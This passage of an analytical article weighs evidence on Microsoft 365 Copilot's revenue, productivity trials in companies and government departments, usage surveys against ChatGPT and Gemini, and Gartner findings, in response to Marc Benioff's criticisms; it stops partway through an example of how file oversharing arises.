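At full price, 30 million Copilot seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year. The actual amount must be lower, because large customers get discounts and small businesses can buy a cheaper plan. In April, Microsoft said its AI business as a whole was earning at a rate of $37 billion a year. The 20 million Copilot seats it had at the time would have brought in $7.2 billion a year at list price, so Copilot made up at most about a fifth of Microsoft's AI revenue. The rest came from other products and from cloud customers.

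There is some indirect evidence that Copilot seats bring in real money. In the quarter to June 2026, Microsoft's revenue from commercial Microsoft 365 subscriptions rose by 16% on an adjusted basis, while the number of seats rose by only 6%, so the average seat brought in about 9% more than a year before. Microsoft credited its premium products, including Copilot, E5 and the first E7 sales, but didn't separate their contributions. In the following quarter, subscription revenue rose by 17% before adjustment, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results release.

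Outsiders now have less information about Copilot's revenue. 陆 (2026) reported in *微软最新财报出炉*, for the Chinese business site Yicai, that Microsoft reduced its three reporting segments to two in October 2026. Office subscriptions and Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, used to be in different segments. Both are now in a segment called Agents and Infra, which has $76.8 billion in quarterly revenue and in which Copilot's contribution is almost invisible.

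Usage charges may eventually be more informative than seat counts. Nadella said in October that the number of Copilot customers using credits under usage-based billing had grown by more than 75% in a quarter, but again he didn't give the starting number. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, expects office customers to adopt the new pricing more slowly than programmers did. Microsoft has also postponed default usage billing for small businesses from 2 November to 1 December, with an adjustable limit that starts at 4,000 credits per user per month.

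### Why capital spending is a poor yardstick

Microsoft expects to spend about $170 billion on data centres, processors and other long-term assets in 2026, but most of that money isn't for Copilot, its best-known AI product. Comparing Copilot's annual revenue, which is at most $10.8 billion, with the full $170 billion is therefore misleading, though it works out to about six cents for each dollar spent.

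Hood said in January 2026 that new computing capacity goes to Microsoft's own AI products, including Copilot and GitHub Copilot, as well as to meeting Azure customers' growing demand, equipping research teams and replacing worn-out servers and network equipment. She gave no amounts for each, but the revenue figures suggest that Azure is the largest use. Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) reports that Azure brought in $33.17 billion in the quarter to September. At that rate it would bring in about $133 billion a year, twelve times the ceiling on Copilot's revenue. Both Azure's revenue and Microsoft's capital spending include a lot of ordinary computing unrelated to AI.

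Microsoft can also move computing capacity from one use to another. In the last quarter of 2025, it ran its existing machines more efficiently, gave some of the freed capacity to Azure, and earned revenue from it in the same quarter. If Copilot failed, Microsoft could rent much of Copilot's computing power to other customers, at least while demand exceeds supply. But while processors are scarce, Microsoft gives up Azure revenue whenever it keeps one for Copilot. That it continues to do so suggests it expects Copilot to pay off, though it could be wrong.

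Timing distorts the ratio further. A seat brings in its $360 over one year, while a processor works for several years and a building for decades. In July, Microsoft extended the period over which it expects to use its data centres from 15 years to 25. This accounting change also moved some leases out of capital spending, so the $170 billion isn't strictly comparable with earlier forecasts. About three quarters of the $45.2 billion Microsoft spent in the quarter to September went on shorter-lived equipment, mainly processors, according to 陆. When an analyst asked in July what would happen if the industry had built too much, Hood replied that Microsoft could slow its purchases of this equipment.

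A fairer test would compare Copilot's revenue with the cost of running it, which Microsoft doesn't publish separately. In the quarter to June, the gross margin of the segment that then contained Office fell slightly, and Hood attributed this to increased use of Copilot. The segment's operating profit was still 58% of its revenue, so Copilot was evidently not ruining the Office business. But because an idle seat costs Microsoft almost nothing, it can make its best margin on the customers who use Copilot least, until their contracts come up for renewal.

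## Trials that measured what Copilot does for workers

On the podcast, Benioff said that customers were not finding themselves transformed by Copilot. Unlike sales figures, a trial can at least partly settle whether that is true, by comparing employees who have Copilot with similar employees who don't.

Finding similar employees is difficult because people who volunteer to test an AI tool tend to like AI already, and they may be quicker or better organised than colleagues who don't volunteer. The best solution is to assign licences at random. The two groups should then be alike on average except for their access to Copilot, so Copilot is the most likely cause of any clear difference that appears later.

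### The experiment at 66 companies

Microsoft ran a trial of this kind with 66 large companies between September 2023 and October 2024. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 office workers, half of whom received a licence, for about six months. Each company could buy only 300 licences at the time and agreed to hand out at least 50 of them at random. Workers with a licence were free to ignore Copilot. Both groups could also use other AI tools such as ChatGPT, so the trial measured what Copilot added to the tools people already had.

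The researchers used activity records from Outlook, Teams and Word, which show, for example, how long a person spends reading and answering email. They didn't ask anyone how much time Copilot saved. The records don't include what people wrote, so the researchers couldn't tell whether anybody's work got better.

| Outcome | Average before the trial | Effect of receiving a licence | Estimated effect on regular users |
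|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email | 11.7 hours a week | 1.3 hours less | 3.6 hours less |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 hours a week | 0.3 hours less | 0.8 hours less |
| Email conversations replied to | 13.6 a week | No clear change | No clear change |
| Time in scheduled Teams meetings | 5.2 hours a week | No clear change | No clear change |
| Time in Word | 1.6 hours a week | No clear change | No clear change |
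| Time from first edit to completion, documents with several editors | 12 days | 1.7 days less | 3 days less |
| Documents completed | 0.8 a week | No clear change | No clear change |

The saving of 1.3 hours a week, or about 16 minutes per working day, is the most reliable figure in the literature on Copilot. It is an average over everyone who received a licence, including those who never opened Copilot. People with Copilot read slightly fewer emails but replied to about as many conversations as before, so they handled much the same correspondence in less time.

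The 3.6 hours deserve more caution. They are an estimate for people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks because they had received a licence. The method takes the average saving and divides it by the increase in regular use that the licences caused. One can work backwards to find that increase:

1.29 hours ÷ 3.56 hours = 0.36

So about 36% of the people who received licences became regular users as a result, and the calculation attributes the entire time saving to them. That is correct only if everyone else saved nothing. People who used Copilot in a third of the weeks presumably saved a little time too, in which case the regular users saved less than 3.6 hours.

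A 2026 revision of the paper cut the estimated saving for people who used Copilot by almost half. According to Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, the 80% of licence holders who used the tool spent about two hours a week less on email in the second half of the trial, a cut of roughly 17%. The more reliable estimate, which covers everyone who was offered a licence, was almost unchanged at 1.4 hours.

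### Why meetings stayed the same length

People used Copilot more in Teams than in any other program, mostly to summarise meetings, but they spent no less time in meetings. One explanation is that Copilot makes meetings more useful, so people move more work into them. A companion paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of holding more brainstorming sessions.

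The other explanation is that an employee can reorganise her own inbox on the first day, but can shorten a weekly meeting only if everyone who attends it agrees. The typical licence holder in the trial had one close colleague with Copilot. Dillon and colleagues favour this explanation, and the results for email and documents fit it. They found no significant difference in how much people changed their habits when more of their colleagues had licences. But even in the half of the sample with more licensed colleagues, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average, so this comparison is weak evidence about a company that gives it to everyone.

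The trial mostly supports Benioff on the question of transformation. People completed no more documents and took on no new kinds of work that the researchers could detect. They did the same job but spent less time on email. However, the trial could not have found a company-wide transformation, because no company in it had enough licences to attempt one.

### How many licence holders used it

Over 90% of licence holders tried Copilot at least once. The average licence holder used it in 41% of the weeks, and only 1.6% used it every week. The share using it was 55% in the first weeks and settled at about 37% in the last two months.

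Use varied widely between companies. The average licence holder used Copilot in 6.3% of the weeks at one company and 75% at another. Which company people worked for predicted their use far better than how much time they had previously spent on email, meetings and documents. Dillon and colleagues suspect that training and management explain some of the differences between companies, but they had no data on either.

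With differences that large, Benioff and Microsoft could both have been describing real customers.

Three of the trial's four authors work at Microsoft Research (the fourth, Christopher Stanton, is at Harvard Business School), and Microsoft's marketing team recruited the companies. The team could have picked companies where Copilot was likely to do well, and all of them had volunteered as early adopters. But licences were assigned at random, which makes the comparison between licence holders and their colleagues much harder to bias. The authors also published several results that don't help Microsoft market Copilot, such as those on meetings.

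### What British civil servants reported

The trial with the most quoted result had no comparison group. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes how 12 British public bodies gave Copilot to 20,000 employees from 30 September to 31 December 2024. In a survey near the end, 7,115 of them estimated how much time it saved them each day by choosing from ranges that ran from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The organisers took the middle of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and calculated an average of 26 minutes a day, which would add up to 13 working days a year.

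Such estimates are shaky because people have to guess how long a task would have taken without Copilot. Both the Government Digital Service and Microsoft, in its summary of the trial, acknowledge that the savings are self-reported.

Only 2% of the survey's respondents had never used Copilot, while the activity data show that about a fifth of licence holders hadn't used it in the previous 30 days. The two measures aren't identical, but the gap suggests that people who ignored Copilot also ignored the survey. If non-respondents saved half as much time as respondents (an invented proportion), the average over all 20,000 would be about 18 minutes.

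HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, was one of the 12 bodies and also ran its own trial, allocating 3,000 licences at random across its job roles. Collab365's *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline* gives the reported saving as 2–3% of the working week, about an hour for a full-time employee, after HMRC adjusted for uneven use and for bias in who answered. That is about 12 minutes a day, less than half the cross-government figure. The random allocation makes the users more typical of the department, but the time saving is still their own estimate.

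### The Department for Work and Pensions' 19 minutes

The most recent large British evaluation is from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026). The department gave Copilot licences to 3,549 office staff between October 2024 and March 2025, mostly on a first-come, first-served basis. It then surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 employees without Copilot about the time they spent on eight routine tasks. A comparison group of that size is an improvement on the cross-government trial, although employees weren't randomly assigned to it.

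DWP reported a saving of 19 minutes a day after adjusting for differences between the groups. The estimate was 11 minutes with adjustments for grade, age, type of job and health, and rose to 19 when the analysts also adjusted for interest in AI. They argue that enthusiasts would spend longer on these tasks without Copilot, so failing to adjust for interest hides some of its benefit. That may be true, but the adjustment is doubtful because the survey asked people to recall their earlier interest after months of using Copilot, and a good experience could easily have led them to overstate it.

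It's also unclear what the 19 minutes refer to. The separate estimates for the eight tasks range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 minutes for finding information, and their average is:

(17 + 15 + 20 + 25 + 19 + 26 + 24 + 9) ÷ 8 = 19.4 minutes

So the figure appears to be the average saving per task, not the total saving per day. The total would be 155 minutes, which is hard to believe when only 30% of the same users said Copilot saved them more than an hour a day. People probably overestimated their time on individual tasks, and not everybody does all eight tasks every day. The 19 minutes and the cross-government 26 measure different things, so they can't be compared directly.

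Users also rated the quality of their work about half a point higher than non-users did on a seven-point scale. In interviews, some users called Copilot helpful but not transformative, which is close to Benioff's claim, though less harshly worded.

### Why the British results seem to disagree

*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), from the Department for Business and Trade, found no evidence that Copilot had made the department more productive, so it looks much less favourable than the cross-government report. Yet the department was one of the 12 bodies in the cross-government trial, and its 1,000 licence holders used the same product in the same three months.

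About 70% of the participants had volunteered, and the department picked the rest at random. It asked them all to keep a diary for a week, and 300 people returned usable diaries. For each task, they recorded how long it had taken with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it.

The department then made two deductions that the other evaluators didn't. It counted the time spent on a task as lost if the person threw away Copilot's output, or if they had taken on the task only because Copilot was available. The diarists believed that Copilot saved them 1.5 hours each time they made a picture, but many didn't use the picture or would never have made one without Copilot. After the deductions, the average picture task was a net loss of half an hour.

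| Task | Claimed saving per task | Saving after deductions |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Summarising research | 1.6 hours | 0.8 hours |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 hours | 0.7 hours |
| Data analysis | 2.0 hours | 0.6 hours |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Writing an email | 0.2 hours | 0.2 hours |
| Presentations | 0.8 hours | None |
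| Generating images | 1.5 hours | 0.5 hours lost |
| Scheduling | None | 0.6 hours lost |

The department published no daily total, but one can estimate it by multiplying the saving for each kind of task by the number of times it occurs in the diaries. The sum is about 610 hours for 300 people in one week:

610 ÷ 300 = about 2 hours a week, or 24 minutes per working day

That is almost the same as the cross-government figure of 26 minutes, so the two evaluations don't contradict each other about time. The match is partly luck, because the methods are so different, and the Department for Business and Trade warns against comparing its results with other departments'. Without the deductions, the same diaries would put the saving at more than four and a half hours a week.

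They differ because the department asked whether the saved time had led to more or better work. Colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement in the people who had it. But the department consulted only six such colleagues and collected little other data on the question, so the result doesn't prove that nothing improved. Some users said they had spent the saved time on strategic work, while others had gone to training sessions or taken a walk at lunchtime.

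The time savings were also uneven. For every kind of task, most reported savings were around zero, and a smaller number of large ones raised the average. A typical use of Copilot may have saved very little time, while an occasional one saved half a day.

| Trial | How people got licences | Minutes saved per working day | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dillon and colleagues | At random | 16, on email alone | Activity records, compared with colleagues without a licence |
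| HMRC, reported by Collab365 | At random | About 12 | Users' estimates, adjusted |
| Government Digital Service | Shared out among 12 public bodies | 26 | Users' estimates |
| Department for Business and Trade | 70% volunteers, 30% at random | About 24, by the calculation above | Users' diaries, with deductions |
| DWP | Largely first come, first served | 19, apparently per task | Survey of users and non-users |

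### Copilot under observation

To check the diaries, the Department for Business and Trade watched 11 employees do invented office tasks, six with Copilot and five without. A researcher timed them, and an analyst who didn't know who had used Copilot marked the results from 1 to 5.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with / without | Quality with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
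| Summarising two reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
| Writing an email | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |
| Making a PowerPoint slide | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |

Copilot did very well on the summaries and badly on the spreadsheet. The PowerPoint result is the most worrying, because the people with Copilot got the facts wrong but finished in little more than half the time, so a survey about time savings would have shown a success.

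Only three people attempted each task with Copilot, and two or three without it, so one slow reader could account for much of the 29-minute gap on the summaries. The department calls the results supplementary. They are still valuable because none of the other government evaluations described here measured both speed and accuracy directly.

The observations also help show how far to trust the diaries. The diarists thought Copilot saved them 12 minutes per email, but the observers measured a saving of 13 seconds. For data analysis, the diarists reported saving 36 minutes, while the observers recorded a loss of four and a half minutes. The tasks weren't the same, and a delicate email to a minister may take far longer than an invented one. Even so, the department's conclusion that bias had only a small effect on its estimates seems too generous on this evidence.

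Less is known about mistakes in everyday use. When the department asked its diarists whether Copilot had ever presented something false or misleading as fact, 22% said yes and 43% said no. Most of the others didn't know or didn't answer. About a third of those who gave a definite answer had therefore noticed an error. That figure measures how many people noticed errors, not how often Copilot made them, so a person who used Copilot 200 times and noticed one mistake counts the same as a person who noticed 50. It also leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

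Copilot did better with meeting notes, and 85% of users at DWP rated the notes' accuracy as good or very good. Most of these users had been at the meetings and could spot a wrong summary, so their ratings are more reliable than they would be on an unfamiliar subject. Searches worked less well for some interviewees, returning documents that shared a word with the request but were otherwise unrelated.

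### Disappointment at the Australian Treasury

The Australian Treasury's trial would have been the best one for Benioff to quote. *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) covers 218 volunteers who used Copilot for 14 weeks, from May to August 2024. The trial had no comparison group, and the evaluators didn't measure time savings. But they asked volunteers what they expected beforehand and what they thought afterwards, which makes it possible to measure disappointment directly.

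Before the trial, 85% of respondents expected Copilot to speed up their work. Afterwards, 49% said it had. The share with a negative view of using Copilot rose from zero to 21%. Most said it had helped with no more than a quarter of their weekly workload. The true results were probably worse, because the evaluators suspected that people who gave up on Copilot also stopped answering surveys.

Of the 49 managers who responded, 80% saw no effect on whether their team's work was on time, and 65% saw none on its quality. Staff were more positive about quality, with 39% saying it had improved and 25% disagreeing.

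Participants complained that Copilot invented information and attributed statements to the wrong people. Checking and correcting its drafts sometimes took longer than writing from scratch. Some preferred ChatGPT or Claude, which they had used elsewhere. The Australian Treasury partly blamed its own security rules, which limited Copilot's internet access. Its volunteers may also have been unusually hard to please, since most had already tried generative AI at home and some of the recruitment material had mentioned ChatGPT and possible productivity gains.

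One employee used Copilot to compare three suppliers' bids against a set of criteria. The job normally took six or seven hours, but with Copilot it took less than one, including the time to check the results. The evaluators received few examples like this. They found no evidence of progress towards better workflows and new approaches to problems, the goal that comes closest to transformation.

More time might have helped, since a Microsoft representative had told the department that people need up to 12 weeks to learn to use Copilot well, which was nearly the length of the trial. In *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026), scientific staff rated Copilot significantly more useful in a second survey than in the first. At the Treasury, however, the share of respondents who used it less than once a week or not at all rose from 24% in the second of five short surveys to 40% in the last.

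A wider Australian trial, with nearly 6,000 licences across 56 agencies, had a more positive headline result. The Decoder's *Australian government pilots Microsoft Copilot with mixed results* reports time savings of up to an hour a day. That figure is the maximum, though, and the Digital Transformation Agency, which ran the trial, acknowledges that the participants volunteered.

### How old the evidence is

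Microsoft updates Copilot continually, so the date of a trial is the best guide to the version it tested. Some of the 66 companies handed out licences in September 2023, before Copilot went on general sale that November. The Treasury tested Copilot in mid-2024. The cross-government trial and the two British departments' evaluations took place between October 2024 and March 2025.

The dates of these trials make them well suited to judging Benioff's remark of January 2025, but the language models behind Copilot are far better now. The Excel and PowerPoint results are probably the most outdated. Copilot did worse than unaided civil servants at data analysis in early 2025, and a repeat with current models could easily produce the opposite result.

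Better models won't necessarily change the results on meetings. If meetings stayed the same length because colleagues have to agree to shorten them, better summaries won't help, but giving Copilot to a whole company might. Some of Microsoft's customers have now done this. A randomised trial among them would need to assign Copilot to whole teams or offices, since one person can't change a team's habits alone.

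### When a licence pays for itself

Copilot doesn't have to transform anything to be worth buying. Suppose an employee costs her company $40 an hour, including taxes and benefits. A licence costs $30 a month, so it pays for itself once it gives the company this much extra working time:

$30 ÷ $40 per hour = 0.75 hours = 45 minutes a month

That is about two minutes per working day. The Australian Treasury did a similar calculation for a mid-level official and got 13 minutes a week, or 56 minutes a month.

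The 45 minutes have to be usable, meaning that the employee spends them on something her employer values. Savings of two minutes here and there may not be usable. If only half of the saved time is, Copilot has to save 90 minutes a month. If only 37% of licence holders use Copilot, as in the later weeks of the 66-company trial, each user has to save about two usable hours a month to cover the cost of everybody's licence.

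Even so, the measured savings clear this bar easily. The average licence holder in that trial saved 1.3 hours a week on email, which already takes the idle licences into account:

1.3 hours × 52 ÷ 12 = 5.6 hours a month

At $40 an hour, that time is worth about $225, over seven times the price of the licence. The company would break even if it got useful work out of 13% of that time. It would also have to pay for training, and three hours would cost $120 per employee, or four months of licence fees. If a manager has to spend an hour correcting a slide that Copilot got wrong, that cancels the saving needed to break even that month.

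If Copilot frees 45 usable minutes a month and causes no such trouble, the company has made a sensible purchase. But a full-time employee works about 170 hours a month, so 45 minutes is less than 0.5% of her time. She still has the same job and attends the same meetings, and her manager would probably tell an evaluator that nothing had changed. Even the full 5.6 hours would be only about 3% of her working time, which is a very good return on $30 but would not transform her job.

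## Surveys, usage records and reported failures

According to most accounts of the podcast, Benioff said that customers barely use Copilot, and do so only when they have no ChatGPT licence. The trials offer little evidence on the comparison with ChatGPT because they measured only Copilot use, so people who have both tools are a better source.

### When employees have both tools

Recon Analytics, a US market research firm, surveys adults every week about the AI tools they use. State of AI's *Platform vs. Point Solution* reports the firm's results for employees with a choice of tools, drawn from a survey of over 150,000 people. Of those with access to both Copilot and ChatGPT, 76% chose ChatGPT and 18% chose Copilot. When Google's Gemini was also available, 70% chose ChatGPT, 18% chose Gemini and 8% chose Copilot.

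So Benioff was right that people who have both tools tend to choose ChatGPT, by about four to one. But people who prefer one tool often keep using another. In Recon Analytics' results for summer 2026, 52% of AI users named a second tool that they used regularly. Among people who had recently changed their main tool and answered a follow-up question, about 90% still used the old one. An employee may well write in ChatGPT and use Copilot to summarise her meetings.

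State of AI also reports that 35.8% of employees with access to Copilot use it, close to the 37% of licence holders who used it in a typical week late in the 66-company trial. That is more than "barely", but a company paying for all of those employees to have access may be dissatisfied.

In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal's *Microsoft’s pivotal AI product is running into big problems* reported Recon figures showing that the share of people with Copilot as their first choice fell from 18.8% in July 2025 to 11.5% in late January. Gemini's share rose from 12.8% to 15.7%. People who had left Copilot said they found better quality elsewhere, and some complained about Copilot's usage limits.

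It isn't clear which group the 11.5% is a share of. The Wall Street Journal describes it as a share of Copilot subscribers, which would mean that almost nine in ten paying customers preferred something else. TechFinitive's *Microsoft is pushing Copilot AI hard; figures suggest users are less convinced* says it is a share of subscribers to any AI chatbot, which would put Copilot in third place or lower in a crowded market. The second reading fits the Gemini figures better and is much less damning.

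Copilot's share could fall even as its use grew. Microsoft's count of daily Copilot users rose tenfold in the year to January 2026, but rival products were growing too. Many of the new users had Copilot because their employer had bought it, so they had less reason to prefer it.

### What companies buy and what people use

AI platforms rank very differently by what companies buy than by what employees use. *The State of Enterprise AI*, by the research firm Morning Consult, lists the platforms that businesses have approved or are using. Data on employees comes from Recon's surveys and the logs of DeskTime, which makes time-tracking software for offices. TechRadar's *Could ChatGPT suffer Firefox’s fate?* (2026) reports DeskTime's results from more than 50,000 users over three years.

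| Measure | Copilot | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved or in use at the largest companies (Morning Consult) | 73% | 44% (Enterprise version) | 47% | 20% |
| Named among a person's top three AI tools for work, June 2026 (Recon Analytics) | 9% | 29% | 19% | 5% |
| Named as first choice for work, June 2026 (Recon Analytics) | 4% | 21% | 8% | 2.3% |
| Share of time spent on AI tools, January to April 2026 (TechRadar) | About 1% | 74.7% | 14.4% | 8.6% |

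Copilot leads by a wide margin in the top row but is far behind in the others. This is partly because the rows cover different people. A company counts towards the 73% even if it has approved Copilot for only one department, and most of its staff will never appear in a survey as users. The Recon percentages include people whose employers don't use Microsoft's software. Copilot is also less popular among smaller businesses. Among businesses of all sizes, most of which have fewer than 100 employees, Morning Consult puts Gemini at 55%, ChatGPT at 48% and Copilot at 45%.

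Recon Analytics' June figures don't quite support its conclusion that Copilot is "a product people have rather than a product people pick". About 44% of the people who use Copilot for work put it first (4 ÷ 9). The same calculation gives 42% for Gemini and 46% for Claude, which doesn't come free with spreadsheet software. ChatGPT, at 72%, is the only one of the four that most of its users prefer. Copilot stands out for how few people use it for work, given how many companies have bought it.

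The firm's newest figures show a small further loss for Copilot. Over 13 weeks from late June 2026, it asked 31,569 AI users whether they had changed their primary tool in the past three months. Among those who named both the old tool and the new one, 388 had moved to Copilot and 496 had left it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all gained. An employer or team covered the cost for 65% of the paying users who moved to Copilot.

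Recon publishes its surveys to sell fuller reports to clients, so it has some interest in a striking headline but no obvious stake in which assistant wins. The sample is a larger problem, because Recon says the survey covers consumers and individuals choosing tools for their own work, and doesn't measure enterprise contracts. Recon also reports one figure for "Microsoft Copilot", without separating the free chatbot from the paid product.

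Time is a poor measure of Copilot, which is supposed to condense an hour's meeting into a summary that takes a minute to read. This weakens DeskTime's 1% figure, which looks like the worst result for Microsoft because it comes from records of behaviour. If DeskTime classifies time by program or website, it would also count Copilot in Word as time in Word. TechRadar doesn't say how many of the tracked employees had a Copilot licence. Total time on AI tools nearly tripled from 2023 to 2024 and nearly tripled again the following year, so even a constant 1% share would mean people spent much more time in Copilot.

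Copilot's position looks weak but not hopeless in other surveys. In Morning Consult's *Microsoft Copilot Is at a Make-or-Break Moment*, 36% of people who know the Copilot brand use it every month, compared with about 57% for ChatGPT and Gemini. Morning Consult found that awareness of Copilot had risen, while Recon found that it had fallen from 58% to 49% of weekly AI users in a year. PYMNTS's *The AI You’re Given vs. the AI You Chose* credits Copilot with the largest lift from workplace exposure, at 10 points, though Gemini and Claude are only a point behind. It also estimates that using Copilot at work leads about 7 million people to use it at home.

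Employees' preference for other tools isn't unique to Copilot. Dynamic Business' *Turns out employees do not trust the AI tools their companies picked* reports on a Gartner labour survey in which 88% of employees with AI tools from their employer also used personal ones for work. But people with a subscription from their employer do seem more likely to use AI for work. According to Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work*, 76% of employed people with such a subscription use AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who pay for their own and 38% of free users.

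Some of the surveys in this debate come from Microsoft's competitors. Google (2026) hired an outside firm to run a blind survey comparing Gemini users with Copilot users. These measures can reduce bias, but a sponsor still decides what to ask about and whether to publish. Salesforce's *New survey finds data gap limits workplace value as AI adoption accelerates*, produced with the pollster YouGov, found that most workers favor tools like ChatGPT, Claude or Salesforce's own Slack AI. Yet 76% of the workers said their preferred tools couldn't reach company data or the context of their work, a problem Microsoft sells Copilot to fix.

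### Microsoft's own usage studies

Microsoft has much better records of Copilot use than any survey firm has. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 5.5 million sessions from Copilot's chat window. A language model sorted the requests into categories, and the researchers, all at Microsoft, saw only the totals.

Almost a quarter of the requests in one week of February 2026 were for editing text, and about a tenth were general questions. Data analysis, including in Excel, made up 1.5%. In an earlier sample, requests for information fell from 38% to 33% of the total between June and September 2025, while requests to improve a piece of writing rose from under 22% to 28.5%. Counts and colleagues interpret this as people moving from using Copilot as a search engine to working with it, though they acknowledge that the number of searches may not have fallen.

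An estimated 82–89% of Copilot chat is for work, compared with 27% of ChatGPT use. The total amount of work use could easily still be larger in ChatGPT, which had about 900 million weekly users in early 2026, when Microsoft had sold 15 million Copilot seats.

Comparing work requests is more informative. People use both products mainly for writing, but Copilot users ask for information more often than people using ChatGPT for work do, and about a third of the Copilot users' questions concern their own company. This is the study's best evidence that grounding matters to users, because they would have little reason to ask Copilot different kinds of questions if it were only a worse ChatGPT.

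None of this settles whether people barely use Copilot, because a sample of sessions leaves out every employee who never started one. This sample also includes users of the free version and excludes some of the use that companies pay for, namely commands given inside a document, such as a request to summarise an email thread in Outlook.

Microsoft's other study of chats, the *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report*, has the same limits. It found that 49% of more than 100,000 conversations supported "cognitive work", a broad category that includes analysing information, solving problems, evaluating and thinking creatively.

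A third Microsoft study looked at what people did in their other programs. According to Collab365's *Study of millions of Copilot Chat sessions shows how people really use workplace AI*, it compared the change in activity among heavy users, who had used AI more than 100 times in 20 weeks, with the change among other employees over the same period. Heavy users' actions rose by an extra 21.2% in productivity programs and an extra 7.1% in communication programs. A log of actions isn't enough to tell whether they got more done, spent longer tidying up drafts, or had started using AI heavily because a busy period was coming.

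### Accounts from individual companies

The most quoted figure on idle seats comes from analysts at the bank Citi, who found that some companies were using only about 10% of the Copilot seats they paid for, according to The Wall Street Journal. The analysts mentioned "disorganized data silos" as a problem for Copilot, meaning company information kept in separate systems.

TechFinitive left out the qualifier "some companies" and reported that only 10% of Copilot seats were in use. Microsoft disputed this and told the site that most paid seats were being used. Microsoft's statement and the original claim about some companies could both be true, since a few companies with very low use would hardly affect the total. Use varied so widely between companies in the 66-company trial that a company could plausibly be at 10% without being typical. Neither Citi's note, as reported, nor Microsoft's reply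 gives the overall share of paid seats in use, which would settle the dispute.

Amgen is the best example in support of Benioff's claim. The drugmaker announced in spring 2024 that it would buy Copilot for 20,000 employees, and Microsoft promoted Amgen as a customer in three case studies. Thirteen months later, Amgen's employees were using ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Is Wowing Office Workers, Posing a Problem for Microsoft* (2025). Amgen had expanded its use of ChatGPT in early 2025 because the technology had improved and employees found it helpful for research and summarising scientific documents. Sean Bruich, a senior vice president, praised OpenAI for making its product "fun to use".

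This is close to what Benioff described on the podcast, and was happening at about the same time. Thurrott's *Report Confirms Microsoft’s Copilot Struggles* adds that OpenAI had over 3 million paying business users by June 2025, 50% more than at the start of the year. But Amgen is one company, and journalists can select dissatisfied customers just as Microsoft's marketing team can select happy ones. Amgen's staff also do an unusual amount of scientific reading, for which a strong language model probably matters more than access to email.

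Cost and bugs had put off some of the earliest customers. In *Microsoft Customers Pause on Office AI Assistant Due to Budgets, Bugs*, Holmes described a lukewarm response at businesses such as Ascendion, a technology consulting firm, although many customers remained optimistic that Copilot would improve.

In early 2025, around the time of the podcast, Nadella sent a frustrated email to a senior executive because the business version of Copilot couldn't help him with a public web page open in Microsoft's browser, according to people familiar with the email who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. Microsoft fixed that problem. Users still had trouble a year later with how the various Copilots worked together, and the company's customer surveys showed that the number of versions confused people.

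Over the same year, the AI adoption rate in Microsoft's sales organisation rose from about 20% to more than 70%. Microsoft had told managers to bring up AI use in performance discussions, so some of the increase may reflect a wish to please managers rather than a preference for Copilot. The rise still suggests that low use in a company can be a management problem as much as a fault in the product.

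### What Gartner found in 2024

Benioff correctly quoted Gartner's figure of 6% for companies moving to wide adoption. The figure comes from *Copilot for Microsoft 365* (Goss, Cain and Roth, 2024), which Gartner published that August. Another 60% of respondents were running pilots, and 48% planned to move to a small-scale deployment in 2024 or 2025.

He left out the result most favorable to Microsoft, that 90% would fight to keep Copilot. In the same survey, 72% had trouble fitting it into their daily routine and 57% said engagement declined quickly. These figures can all be right, since an employee may refuse to give up a tool she opens twice a week, particularly if somebody else pays for it. But Quiroz-Gutierrez described the respondents as 132 IT leaders, while the 90% and 72% refer to employees, so the survey may partly record what managers believed about their staff.

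Benioff used Gartner much more loosely in his October post, which said Copilot was "spilling data everywhere" and leaving customers to clean up the mess. Gartner's published summaries don't contain that claim. Goss and colleagues wrote that worries about oversharing and security were significantly affecting deployments. *The State of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Cain, Goss and Roth, 2024), which Gartner published ten days before the post, found that security work took more effort than companies had expected.

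Gartner had warned that companies needed to tidy their files before switching Copilot on, and Benioff presented this as a report of leaks. His point about cleaning up is fair, because customers did face extra work they hadn't planned for, although they had made most of the mess themselves.

His broader complaint had more support. Cain and colleagues wrote that employees found value in Copilot but that "tangible business impact is elusive", a milder form of Benioff's point about transformation. Gartner held the same view in May 2025, when its analyst Dan Wilson told a conference in Sydney that it was still "quite challenging" to find a return that would justify full deployment. Moore's *Gartner: Microsoft Copilot hype offset by ROI and readiness realities* (2025) reported that 40% of the 187 technology leaders in the firm's new survey were still piloting Copilot. Gartner's *Microsoft 365 Copilot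 and Agents* (2026) is more positive, calling Copilot "the enterprise assistant of choice for many", but it warns that wide adoption and value aren't guaranteed.

### How oversharing happens

The complaint about spilled data mostly concerns oversharing. An invented example shows how a company gets there:

1. In 2019, a company opens a shared folder to all staff so that everyone can download the holiday calendar.
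2. In 2023, a manager who needs somewhere to put a draft list of job cuts saves it in a subfolder. The draft inherits the folder's permissions, so every employee may now open it. Nobody notices, because nobody has a reason to look there.
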